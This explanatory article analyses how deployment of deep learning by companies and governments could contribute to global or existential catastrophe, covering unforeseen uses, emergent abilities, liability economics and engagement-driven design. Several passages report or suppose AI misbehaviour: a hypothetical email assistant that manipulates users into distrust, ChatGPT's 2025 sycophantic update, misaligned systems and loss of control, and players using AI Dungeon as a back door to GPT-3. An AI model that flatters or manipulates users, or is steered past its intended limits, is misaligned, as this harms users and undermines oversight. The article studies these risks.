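# Existential-scale risks from the use of deep learning by firms and states

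## What is the worry, and what do its terms mean?

Deep learning is a way of building artificial intelligence (AI) in which software learns its abilities from data instead of being programmed with them by hand. Companies and governments now use such systems in programming, customer service, medicine, policing and many other areas, including many uses the developers did not plan. Some researchers worry that such uses, though each seems sensible to the people who chose it, could lead to a worldwide disaster that no one intended, and in the worst case to human extinction. Some present harms are well documented, but the evidence for the later steps towards catastrophe consists of models, historical analogies and hypothetical scenarios.

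### Deep learning and deployment

A deep learning system is a network of simple processing units arranged in layers. Data enter at one end, each layer transforms what it receives, and an answer comes out at the other. The connections between units have adjustable strengths, called weights. During training, an algorithm changes the weights whenever the network gets something wrong, and over very many rounds the network learns patterns that no programmer put there. In an image system, for example, the early layers come to detect edges and the later ones faces. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, describes deep learning as the basis of all general-purpose AI, meaning systems such as ChatGPT that can do many kinds of task. Unlike a payroll program, a general-purpose model doesn't come with a list of its functions,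 and its makers find out what it can do largely by trying it.

Deployment means putting a trained system to use. A company may offer it to the public through an app. A hospital, bank or ministry may build a system into its own procedures, often one based on another firm's model. The company that made the system may also use it in its own work, which is called internal deployment. Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general models of their time. According to Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, these companies use their newest models internally for weeks or months before a possible release. Anthropic used Mythos Preview, a model with advanced abilities relevant to cyberattacks, internally for at least six weeks before publicly disclosing its existence.

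At least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, according to Bengio and colleagues. In some countries over half the population uses them, while across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share is probably still below 10%. These figures don't show how much of the use is within institutions. Among firms, coding assistants are now common, and in some studies programmers finished certain tasks 20 to 30% faster with them. Developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres. Figures for governments are patchier and older. In its discussion of the spread of AI surveillance, *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) reports that Ring, Amazon's doorbell-camera business, had partnerships with more than 2,000 American police departments by 2022. It also cites Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie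 Endowment for International Peace, who found governments using AI surveillance in every major region of the world, in both closed autocracies and advanced democracies.

### What can go unforeseen

An unanticipated use is a use, or an effect of a use, that the developer did not plan for before releasing the system. The term covers different failures of foresight, and two short stories in *TASRA*, by the Berkeley computer scientists Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell (2023), help distinguish them.

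In one story, scientists publish an algorithm that uses public and purchasable data to answer questions about a person. Employers unexpectedly begin to ask it whether an applicant is likely to be arrested within the year. In the other, a technology company releases an assistant that drafts emails and privately explains each draft to the user. People use it as the company intended, but with an effect the company did not plan. The assistant learns from feedback that users accept more drafts when the explanations make them nervous about the recipient, and over some years a large part of the population becomes distrustful.

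Several uses could also interact. Suppose the police adopt the arrest-predicting algorithm as well. Applicants whom employers turned away are now poorer, and some of them steal. The algorithm directs the police towards the unemployed, the resulting arrests are added to the data, and the next applicants with the same characteristics fare even worse. A developer who carefully tests the email assistant for its intended purpose might catch its effect, provided the tests measure how users feel as well as how often they click. But testing one product for one customer would not reveal the loop between employers and police.

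### Global catastrophe and existential risk

A global catastrophe is very large worldwide harm from which humanity could still recover. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The term goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in 2002 applied it to outcomes that "would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The philosopher Toby Ord defined existential risks in 2020 as risks to humanity's long-term potential. Both definitions include futures in which people survive, such as an irreversible collapse or a permanent worldwide tyranny.

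A war that killed a tenth of humanity would be a global catastrophe, but it would be an existential one only if the survivors could never rebuild. Much of the argument about deployment depends on this difference. It is fairly easy to describe how a bad use of AI could do enormous damage, but much harder to show that nobody could undo it.

### Misuse, accident and structure

For some years analysts sorted the dangers of AI into misuse and accident. Misuse means that somebody uses the technology unethically, most clearly out of malice, as with a forged video meant to disrupt an election or a small drone that steers its own explosive charge. An accident is harm from a system that behaves in a way nobody intended, such as a self-driving car that misreads the road. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that both categories focus only on the last step before the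 harm, either a person's wrongdoing or a system's malfunction. They wanted to add structure, meaning the way a technology changes the incentives and circumstances under which people make decisions.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's historical example is the European railway system before the First World War. Interlocking timetables meant that a country had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, and on a prominent reading this helped to bring on the war and widen it. Nobody misused the trains, and they ran as designed. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge that historians still argue over how much the railways mattered, so the example illustrates the idea but doesn't prove it. Their AI example is nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side being able to strike back after an attack. If AI made hidden missiles and submarines easier to track, even a state with purely defensive aims might feel pressure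 to escalate first in a crisis. War could then break out even if no AI system were used in the fighting.

Incentives also affect how machines are designed. When one of Uber's self-driving cars killed someone in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system, but investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an over-sensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt they had to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit. The crash was an accident in the ordinary sense, but better vision software would not have prevented it.

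Negligence is hard to classify under these labels. In the discussion of *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one reader placed negligent but unintended disasters somewhere between accident and misuse, and took the post to mean that they might account for most of the existential risk. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thought "accident" could include cases where someone is to blame, since people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and blame Boeing for them. He would reserve "structural" for cases in which no particular person or organisation was at fault. Shah's usage is clear, but it would explain only part of the Uber crash, because the engineers made a careless choice and the company gave them reasons to make it. It seems better to use the labels to ask different questions about the same event.

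The near-synonym "systemic risk" causes some confusion because it is defined in different ways. Bengio and colleagues divide risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, which result from widespread deployment across society and the economy. The European Union's AI Act uses the term for dangers specific to the most capable general-purpose models. In *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024) applied the Act's definition to 86 academic documents and sorted the risks they found into 13 categories, from discrimination to warfare. They conclude that such risks rarely have a single source and tend to build up gradually. They deliberately recorded the risks scholars describe without judging how plausible they are, so their count measures the spread of concern rather than the size of the danger.

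### Critch and Russell's decision tree

Critch and Russell classify harms by accountability. They start from a technology that has harmed society at large and ask up to five yes-or-no questions about the people who created it, stopping at the first "no", which determines the type of harm.

1. Is there a unified group, such as a company or a military, that is primarily accountable for the technology? If not, the type is diffusion of responsibility. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading algorithms from many firms interacted and took more than 1 trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes, before people intervened and reversed the damage.
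2. Did the creators expect a major impact on society? If not, the harm is "bigger than expected". A company generates hate speech to train its content filter, for instance, and the collection leaks onto the internet.
3. Did they expect a substantial risk to society? If not, the harm is "worse than expected". Governments adopt an AI mediator that settles each small dispute while making their treaties so tangled that they can no longer manage without it.
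4. Did they intend to harm anyone? If not, the type is wilful indifference. A company's automated product tests gain users by causing trouble between them, staff complain, and the company carries on because the strategy pays.
5. Were the creators acting for a state? If not, the type is criminal weaponisation, as when somebody adapts delivery-drone software to carry explosives. If they were, it is state weaponisation, for which mass killing by armed drones in a war is the obvious example.

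Apart from the flash crash, these examples are hypothetical.

Every possible harm fits into one of the categories because each question is answered yes or no. Critch and Russell acknowledge that this proves little, since one could also sort disasters by whether they fell on a prime-numbered day of the month. Their scheme is useful because it gives negligence its own category. The company with the automated product tests belongs there because it knows that something is wrong, though it is not a criminal and has suffered no malfunction.

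The scheme is weak on uses that adopters invent, though, because all five questions concern the creators. A large language model from a frontier developer, for example, has a clear maker that expects it to have a large effect on society. The developer very likely expects serious risk as well, given that AI executives joined leading scientists in 2023 in signing a public statement about extinction. If it intends no harm, then under the fourth question whatever goes wrong counts as wilful indifference, even if the developer took great care and the only surprise was how a bank or a police force used the model. One has to go through the questions again for whoever deployed it.

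### Direct routes and risk factors

A use of AI might cause an existential catastrophe directly, or it might make some other catastrophe more likely. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, borrowing from Ord, call the second kind of cause an existential risk factor. The standard example is war between great powers. Even if such a war did not itself destroy humanity's prospects, it could push the countries involved to use nuclear or biological weapons, or to develop worse ones.

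A little arithmetic shows how this works. Write *F* for the risk factor, here a great-power war, and *C* for an existential catastrophe. Then

P(C) = P(F) × P(C | F) + P(not F) × P(C | not F).

If a deployment raises the chance of *F* by *d* and changes nothing else, the chance of *C* rises by *d* × [P(C | F) − P(C | not F)]. Suppose, with invented numbers, that military AI made a great-power war 2 percentage points more likely, and that such a war made an existential catastrophe 5 percentage points more likely. The added risk would be 0.1 percentage points, or one in a thousand. That is a large increase for a risk of this kind, and a small error in either number would change it considerably.

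Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that AI well short of human level can already raise existential risk indirectly. Rivalry over AI between states could raise the danger of nuclear war and draw attention away from other threats. The algorithms that choose what people see on social media can feed polarisation and false beliefs, which make a population worse at coping with a pandemic. Surveillance AI that helped to build a stable worldwide autocracy would contribute directly, because such an autocracy would itself count as an existential catastrophe on Ord's definition.

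Their paper describes causal links but doesn't estimate their probabilities. It also deliberately leaves AI's benefits largely aside. This is a real gap in the argument, because whether AI is a risk factor overall depends on the balance of harms and benefits. For example, some software helps attackers break into a network, but related software detects intruders.

### How this differs from the fear of a rogue AI

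The better-known worry about AI and extinction is misalignment, an AI system's tendency to act against human intentions. In the classic case, one very capable system pursues its own goals and people cannot stop it. Critch and Russell observed in 2023 that most research papers on existential risk from AI had dealt with that case, and they thought this focus was too narrow.

The worry about deployment applies even if each system does just what its owner asks, as the trains that carried troops to war did in 1914. The harm may come from what the owners want, what they fail to notice, or how their choices combine. A perfect technical solution to misalignment would therefore leave much of the problem unsolved. Rules, treaties and liability would have to address the rest, and they work slowly.

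Still, the two worries overlap. Developers in a race have reason to skimp on safety work, which makes them more likely to deploy a misaligned system. The more decisions institutions have already handed over to AI, the more such a system could do. Bengio and colleagues also define a "passive" loss of control, in which people come to rely on AI so heavily for decisions and other important functions that they gradually lose control without any rebellion by the AI. Critch and Russell imagine something similar in a "production web" of automated companies that trade mostly with one another. These companies acquire their goals by imitating the business leaders they replaced, yet those goals end up at odds with human survival.

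## Why are the uses of deep learning hard to foresee?

To foresee how people will use a new model, its developer has to know what the model can do, what others will build around it, and what they will want from it. Often the developer doesn't fully know the model's abilities even when training ends. Other people's plans are harder to know, because many form only after the model is available.

### What training aims at

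Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and its rivals, learn by predicting text. Developers split the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training adjusts the model's weights so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually came next. Developers don't specify abilities such as translation, arithmetic or giving legal advice in this procedure. CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, describes the abilities of a new model as "discovered, not designed".

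The loss itself is fairly predictable. The most common formula, which Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) discuss in *Small-Scale Experiments*, is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

Here L is the loss, N is the number of weights (also called parameters), D is the amount of training text, and E is the error that would remain however large the model became. Researchers estimate E and the remaining constants from smaller models. As N and D grow, the two terms other than E shrink at a steady rate, so a company can estimate the loss of a very expensive model before paying for it.

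A model's particular abilities are hard to predict, as Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues pointed out in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), an early paper from the AI company Anthropic. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time. A version with 13 billion parameters was correct 8% of the time, and the full model, with 175 billion, 80%. DeepMind's Gopher made a similar jump on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Every version below 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, little better than the 25% expected from guessing, while the version with 280 billion scored 60%.

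A model's average loss is easier to predict than its ability at a particular task. Ganguli and colleagues compared this to the weather, where a seasonal average is easier to forecast than a single day. Three-digit sums, for example, make up a tiny part of the text a model has to predict, so the model can go from failing at them to mastering them while its average loss hardly changes. Because the loss is predictable, investing in a bigger model is less risky, which gives companies a reason to build one before anybody knows what it will be able to do.

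### Are the sudden jumps real?

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. They listed 137 examples. If dangerous abilities emerged in the same way, safety tests on small models would give no warning of them in larger ones.

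A year later Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo asked, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, whether researchers had produced the jumps themselves by the way they marked the answers. Suppose a model gets each digit of an answer right with probability p, and the answer has n digits. If only a perfect answer counts, the model scores about pⁿ. For a five-digit answer, a steady rise in p from 50% to 65%, 80% and 95% takes the score from 3% to 12%, 33% and 77%. The model has improved evenly but the graph looks like a leap. (The calculation treats the digits as independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge isn't true.)

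GPT-3's arithmetic seemed to improve suddenly with model size when each answer was marked simply right or wrong. When Schaeffer and colleagues counted the wrong tokens instead, the improvement was gradual. With more test questions, they found that even the small models got some sums completely right. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two all-or-nothing scores. The researchers also produced "emergence" in image models, where nobody had reported it, by using similarly strict scoring. An article on the result from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI had a section headed "Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Foreseeable".

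That heading overstates what the experiments showed. In *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey of the dispute, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) point out that partial credit can be a bad measure too. A model that adds 4237 and 5487 and answers 2724 instead of 9724 has only one token wrong, so it earns partial credit, but its answer is off by 7,000. Some jumps in performance also remain under partial credit, including those in French-to-English translation and in questions about the periodic table. But the survey also describes a statistical study of thousands of public models that found no sharp jump on any of twelve tests, although gains became erratic beyond a certain model size.

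*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin et al., 2025) offers an explanation that draws on both camps. Training starts from random weights and feeds in the data in random order. The researchers trained small models on addition hundreds of times, changing only the starting weights and data order, and then tested them on longer numbers than those used in training. At some sizes the models fell into two groups, one that could handle the longer sums and one that mostly couldn't. The share of successful models rose gradually with size. Researchers usually train only one model at each size, so they may see a gradual improvement or a sudden jump, depending on chance.

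Zhao and colleagues found the same two groups when they reset the last layers of an existing language model and retrained it 80 times, and the groups stayed separate when they used a continuous score. Their largest model had only 1.5 billion parameters, because repeating the experiment with a large one would cost far too much, so it is unclear whether chance matters as much in frontier models. If it does, even a developer with an excellent theory of scale could only say how likely its next model is to have a given ability.

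### Smooth curves that are still hard to extend

For deployment, whether anybody can predict a model's abilities matters more than whether they arrive suddenly. A year after the mirage paper, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) studied five families of models on twelve multiple-choice tests in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*. On one of the tests, the probability that a model gave to the right answer, among all the things it could write, rose closely with computing power for about 90% of the questions (a correlation above 0.75). But marking a multiple-choice question means comparing the right answer with a few particular wrong ones. When they counted only the options on offer, the figure dropped to about 40%.

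In a hypothetical example, a smaller model gives the right answer a probability of 30%, and a larger model gives it 40%. The larger model may still get the question wrong if the probability of a tempting wrong answer has risen from 25% to 45%. Predicting the score therefore requires predicting how the probabilities of wrong answers will change, as well as that of the right answer. Using a score that gives partial credit did not restore the lost predictability.

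*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier project and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 of them (39%). On the others, performance jumped, fluctuated, got worse with scale or showed no trend. Small choices in the set-up also affected the results. A test of common-sense reasoning showed a clean trend in one research group's experiments and an up-and-down one in another's. Lourie, Hu and Cho note that their findings describe current practice and that better techniques might overcome the difficulty.

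There are signs that predictions of models' performance might improve. A 2026 paper by Lourie, Cho and others attributes much of the trouble with small experiments to carelessly chosen settings, such as how fast the weights change. The researchers found no reliable scaling law when they tried 16 combinations of settings for each model size, but found an accurate one with 256, even for models that train in under an hour. This result is about loss, though. For abilities, they rely on earlier work, which found that models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same abilities, even when nobody can predict those abilities in advance. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) predicts test scores directly, using a neural network trained on the records of many public models. Its average error in predicting accuracy on 66 tasks was 1.99%, against 3.56% for a standard formula.

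As of 2026, the early papers look too pessimistic about forecasting results on existing tests. But all these methods forecast scores on tests that someone has already written, so they are of little help with an ability that no one has thought to look for.

### What people add after training

This first round of training produces a network called a base model, which developers then turn into the products most people use. They train it further on examples and feedback, connect it to tools such as web search or a program that runs code, and build agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Each addition can turn a weak ability into a useful one.

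In programming, for example, many base models can't reliably write the command that calls a tool, so they fail any test that requires one, whatever they have learned about software. *Before They Can Solve* (2026), by researchers at the chip company NVIDIA and two American universities, instead assesses base models using records of successful work by finished agents. Across ten pairs of base and finished models, its rankings agreed closely with how well the finished agents later did on real software repairs. This is good evidence that foresight is possible for a known kind of work, but the method can't be applied to work that no agent has yet done successfully.

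Users can add abilities to a model without training it. Large models became much better at mathematical word problems when researchers prompted them to write out their reasoning step by step, as Berti and colleagues recount. Anyone with access to a model could then do the same. People can also ask several models the same question, or one model many times, and choose among the answers. *The Capability Frontier* (2026) found, across 21 models and 16 benchmarks, that the usual practice of taking one answer from one model can considerably understate what existing systems achieve in combination. It also notes that picking the best of many noisy results makes a system look better than it is.

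A developer may try to limit a model to one use and fail. The makers of AI Dungeon, a fantasy role-playing game, gave GPT-3 extra training for the game. Ganguli and colleagues recount that players could use the game as a back door to GPT-3, because the right inputs would get it to talk about anything.

### Uses that adopters invent

OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 in February 2019 with a list of the uses it expected. The beneficial ones were writing assistants, better dialogue agents, translation and speech recognition, and the harmful ones were misleading news, impersonation, abusive or fake posts, and spam. Much of this came true, but the list left out programming. In 2021, *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues at OpenAI) reported that GPT-3 could write simple programs although nobody had specifically trained it to. In early 2025, *Which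 Economic Tasks Are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic) found that computing and mathematical work made up about 37% of the studied conversations with the company's model Claude.

The largest study of ordinary use is *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues. Practical guidance, looking for information and writing accounted for nearly 80% of conversations, which fits the 2019 list quite well. Programming made up only 4.2% of messages, so Claude's users are evidently not typical. By mid-2025 more than 70% of messages had nothing to do with work, up from about 50% a year earlier. Messages about relationships and personal reflection came to 1.9%. A developer that looked only at percentages might treat this use as marginal, but 1.9% of some 18 billion messages a week is about 340 million.

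Use has also spread across occupations. In January 2026, Anthropic reported that in about half of all occupations, people had used Claude for at least a quarter of the job's tasks, up from a little over a third of occupations a year earlier. These figures measure only the breadth of use, and a task may count after fairly light use.

These studies suggest that developers foresaw the main kinds of use better than the relative importance of each. But the studies mostly count conversations, so they don't show when a ministry has built a model into its benefits system or a bank has tied its lending to one. There is much less public evidence about institutional uses, which carry most of the larger risks.

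Sometimes people miss a possible use of a system even when they both develop and use it. *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) describes such a case at a small American company, whose software proposed new medicines and steered away from toxic ones. A Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons asked the company's scientists how somebody might misuse such technology. When they tried misusing their own system, it took less than six hours to propose 40,000 molecules that it rated as highly toxic, including known chemical warfare agents. The scientists had worked in the field for years, but said they had not considered this possibility before.

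The researchers made none of the molecules. The toxicity of the new ones was only predicted, and anyone who wanted a weapon would still have to produce and deliver it, so the case is weak evidence of how close anyone was to an attack. But a model that predicts which molecules are toxic can be used to find them as well as to avoid them, and the case shows that such a use can go unnoticed even when the model's ability is obvious.

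### When many people use the same system

A use that is harmless for any one person may still cause harm when a million people adopt it. In one of Critch and Russell's stories, a chatbot helps people with stress. Users in a six-month trial report large benefits and almost no regrets, so its makers release a free version for download. More than half of all people in their twenties become regular users. The bot often advises them to "get some distance from their stressors", and many start to think about leaving a job or a degree course. Normally the thought would pass, but their friends have had the same advice and are thinking about leaving too, so whole groups leave together and unemployment rises.

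The trial wasn't careless by ordinary standards, but it recruited individuals, and the harm came from groups of friends. Critch and Russell conclude that a system's proper behaviour depends on how many copies of it are running. For example, recommending Central Park for lunch is good advice for one person, but giving it to a million people on the same day would overcrowd the park. They suggest that AI systems should become more cautious as the number of copies grows, which would require each copy to have at least a rough estimate of that number.

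The story is fiction, but OpenAI had a related experience in April 2025, when it released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users and endorse their doubts and impulses. The company withdrew the update within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025) admits that the automated tests and the trial with a small share of users had looked good, while some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. It adds that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which OpenAI hadn't seen as much a year earlier and hadn't treated as a primary focus. Nobody has shown that the update caused harm on the scale of the story. In both cases, though, average approval in a trial was a poor guide to what the product would do once everybody had it.

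Systems from different makers can interact too. The best-documented case is the stock-market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, which Critch and Russell use as their example of diffused responsibility. According to the official report by the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, a fund company started an automated program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about 4.1 billion dollars. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed trading firms bought some of the contracts and then traded them rapidly among themselves. In one 14-second stretch they exchanged more than 27,000 contracts, while their combined holdings grew by only about 200. This trading raised the volume, which made the fund's program sell faster.

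In four and a half minutes the price of the contract fell by more than 5%. The exchange then halted trading in it for five seconds, which stopped the fall, and prices soon recovered. Some shares had traded at a cent and others at 100,000 dollars, and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades. Observers still disagree about the causes, and prosecutors later blamed a London trader's fake orders for part of the crash. The programs involved followed fairly simple rules and did not use deep learning. If their owners could not foresee how they would interact, it is hard to see why the owners of learned systems would do better. The market did have a circuit breaker, and the damage was undone within the day, but a labour market or an arms race has no comparable way to halt or reverse the damage.

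### The Collingridge dilemma

Letting people use a technology and correcting its harms as they appear often fails, for reasons the British scholar David Collingridge explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, it is easy to change, but nobody knows which changes it needs. By the time its harms are clear, industries, habits and other technologies have developed around it, and changing it is slow and expensive. For example, nobody in 1900 could have described the suburbs that would develop around cars, and it is now hard to change those suburbs so that their residents can live without driving.

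The dilemma is more severe for some forms of deployment than for others. OpenAI could withdraw its flattering update quickly because ChatGPT runs on computers it controls. The makers of the fictional advice bot could not have done the same, because people had downloaded copies that worked offline. A model that a government has written into its procedures may fall somewhere in between, because the supplier can switch it off but the government may no longer have the staff to do without it.

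Collingridge advised decision-makers to assume that they would be wrong, rather than rely on better forecasting, and to prefer technologies whose errors they could find early and correct cheaply. But the flexible option is often slower or less profitable, and the advice doesn't help once someone has taken an irreversible step. The advice also raises a problem for laws that hold a company responsible only for the uses it could reasonably have foreseen.

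### Were the uses foreseen after all?

A good objection to everything said so far is that people did foresee, in writing, what deep learning would be used for. The best evidence is *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), by Brundage, Avin and 24 colleagues. It looked about five years ahead and warned of personalised scam messages produced in bulk, imitations of people's voices, convincing fake videos, armed consumer drones and the automated analysis of mass surveillance data.

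Much of what was predicted has happened, some of it quickly. In 2019 criminals who apparently used a cloned voice persuaded the head of a British energy firm to transfer 220,000 euros. In 2024 an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong paid out about 25 million dollars after a video call in which the colleagues on screen were fake. Cheap drones became a central weapon of the war in Ukraine, although human pilots steered most of them. Other predicted scenarios have not happened, such as one in which a cleaning robot carries a bomb into a finance ministry and detonates it when it recognises the minister's face.

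This is a respectable record, and it shows that some harms could be foreseen. But a long list of possible harms will contain some that occur, and a government in 2018 couldn't tell from the list which ones deserved its money. More importantly, the report covered only malicious use. It expressly excluded accidents, indirect effects such as mass unemployment, and dangers that arise from the interaction of people who mean no harm. We can therefore learn little from its success about the kind of risk discussed here. Criminals' aims are old and fairly stable, so we can ask how a fraudster would use a new tool. It is much harder to work out how a new tool will affect an economy when all its users have legitimate aims.

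Forecasts of AI's abilities have done worse, mainly about when abilities would arrive. In 2021 the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict the best AI benchmark scores as of June 2022. They predicted 12.7% on a set of competition mathematics problems, where the actual score was 50.3%, and 57.1% on MMLU, where it was 67.5%. But progress on making image systems resistant to inputs designed to fool them was slower than they had forecast.

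In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked participants when an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils. The AI experts put the probability of this happening by 2025 at 8.6%, and the superforecasters, people with outstanding records in predicting world events, put it at 2.3%. It happened in July 2025. The timing would have surprised the participants, but hardly any of them would have been surprised that an AI eventually reached this level.

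People have also expected uses much too early, even when they correctly forecast what the software would be able to do. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of deep learning, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because within five years, or perhaps ten, software would read scans better than they did. Ten years later hospitals were still hiring them. Software did become good at reading many kinds of scan, but radiologists also do other work, and liability, habit and old computer systems slow adoption in hospitals.

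The scale of use may be the hardest thing to predict, and it is probably the most important for a catastrophe, since a flawed adviser that is only a nuisance at a thousand users may alter a society at half a billion. In 2019, OpenAI listed dialogue agents among the uses it expected. Yet when it released ChatGPT in November 2022 as a research preview to collect feedback, the size of the public response surprised its own staff.

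## How does the profit motive shape what firms deploy?

When a company decides whether and how widely to release an AI system, it weighs what the release will earn against what it may cost the company. Costs that fall on other people, called externalities, count only if a customer, a court or a regulator makes the company bear them. Even a company without rivals would have this problem, though competition can make it worse.

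### Disasters larger than the company

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has $50 billion in assets. A new deployment would earn it $2 billion but has a 1-in-1,000 chance of doing $10 trillion of harm to other people. If the disaster happens, the victims can recover at most what the company owns. Its shareholders don't have to pay the rest, because the law limits their losses to what they invested.

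The company's expected loss is therefore 50 billion divided by 1,000, or 50 million dollars, and its expected net gain is 1.95 billion. The expected harm to society is 10 trillion divided by 1,000, or 10 billion dollars. Subtracting the 2 billion in earnings leaves an expected net loss of 8 billion.

In general, let G be the gain, p the chance of disaster, H the harm and A the company's assets. Then

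company's expected gain = G − p × min(H, A)

society's expected gain = G − p × H

where min(H, A) is the smaller of the two. Once H exceeds A, a worse disaster costs the company nothing extra. It would make the same choice if the harm were 100 trillion dollars, or human extinction. In the example it would go ahead at any risk below 4%, while society only breaks even at 1 in 5,000. Spending on safety suffers in the same way. A precaution that halved the risk would be worth 5 billion dollars to society and 25 million to the company, which would refuse to pay 30 million for it.

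Now suppose the possible harm is 10 billion dollars, which the company could pay. If the chance of harm is 1 in 1,000, the company and society each face an expected cost of 10 million and an expected net gain of 1.99 billion. If the chance rose to one in four, the expected cost would be 2.5 billion, more than the 2 billion gain, and the company would drop the plan out of self-interest. Liability has this effect only if the victims can trace the harm to the company and prove it in court.

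The example leaves out what customers gain beyond the price they pay. If that came to 8 billion dollars, society would break even. The example also assumes that the owners can lose only the firm's assets. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, cites economic models in which a bankrupt firm also loses its future profits, and that prospect can make it more careful. (Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, though it did not fund the research.) If the owners stood to lose 3 trillion dollars, the deployment would have an expected cost to them of 3 billion, and they would turn it down. The gap between the owners' interests and society's is therefore widest for a small company with a very powerful product. A firm that is already close to failing for lack of sales has even less reason to spend on safety.

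Economists call a firm "judgment-proof" when it could not pay for the harm it might do, and good evidence from other industries shows that this affects how firms behave. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) found that after Texas made oil and gas producers insure against environmental damage, many small producers with poor environmental records left the business and pollution fell.

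Trout asked which AI companies could pay a claim of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could, while several start-ups could not. He was unsure about OpenAI, which investors valued at $300 billion in March 2025. In September 2026, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was seeking funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Trout concluded that limited assets are not the industry's main problem. He doubted that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash to cover an accident.

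A disaster costing 20 billion dollars would be small by the standards of existential risk, and no AI company could pay for one costing 10 trillion. After an extinction there would be no court to make anyone pay. The company's directors would die too, but this adds little to the financial calculation. If ten directors each valued their own lives at 10 million dollars, close to the figure American regulators use, a 1-in-1,000 risk of extinction would add only 100,000 dollars to the expected cost. Most people also care about their families and about strangers, and that may restrain them far more than the finances do.

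### Clicks, approval and sales

A company can't easily measure whether its product is good for people, but it can measure clicks, approval and sales. These often go together with benefit, since people tend to come back to things that help them, but problems arise when a company optimises for them. In an A/B test, for example, a company shows two versions of a product to different groups of users and keeps the one that scores better. Over thousands of tests, it will keep every change that raises the score, including changes that don't help anyone.

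Critch and Russell use the word "racketeering" for a pattern in which a system trained to increase engagement learns to create problems that make people depend on it more. In their story, an email assistant learns in this way to make its users nervous. When Julia invites one user to a party, the assistant drafts a reply and advises him not to mention his earlier plans with Kevin, because she might be jealous or offended.

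In their story, a company's automated tests gain users by causing trouble between users that only the company's own tools can resolve. Staff complain but nothing changes, so one employee brings in outside auditors. The auditors can't work out what the testing system is doing, and no law requires it to be understandable. They find no fault, and the company keeps growing.

Social media companies have used engagement to rank posts for years. *Five Points for Anger, One for a 'Like'* (Merrill and Oremus, *Washington Post*, 2021) describes how Facebook did this, drawing on the company's internal documents. From 2017, Facebook's ranking formula counted an emoji reaction, including the angry face, as worth five likes. The company's data scientists later found that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation or abuse. In September 2020, Facebook reduced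 the weight of the angry face to zero. Users then saw less misinformation and disturbing material but were as active as before, so the old formula had done harm for three years without increasing activity.

What engages Twitter users can differ from what they want. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues had roughly 800 users rate tweets that the platform's algorithm had chosen for them and the latest tweets from accounts they followed. Among political tweets, 62% of the algorithm's choices expressed anger, compared with 52% of the latest tweets from followed accounts. Users slightly preferred the algorithm's selection overall, but not its political tweets.

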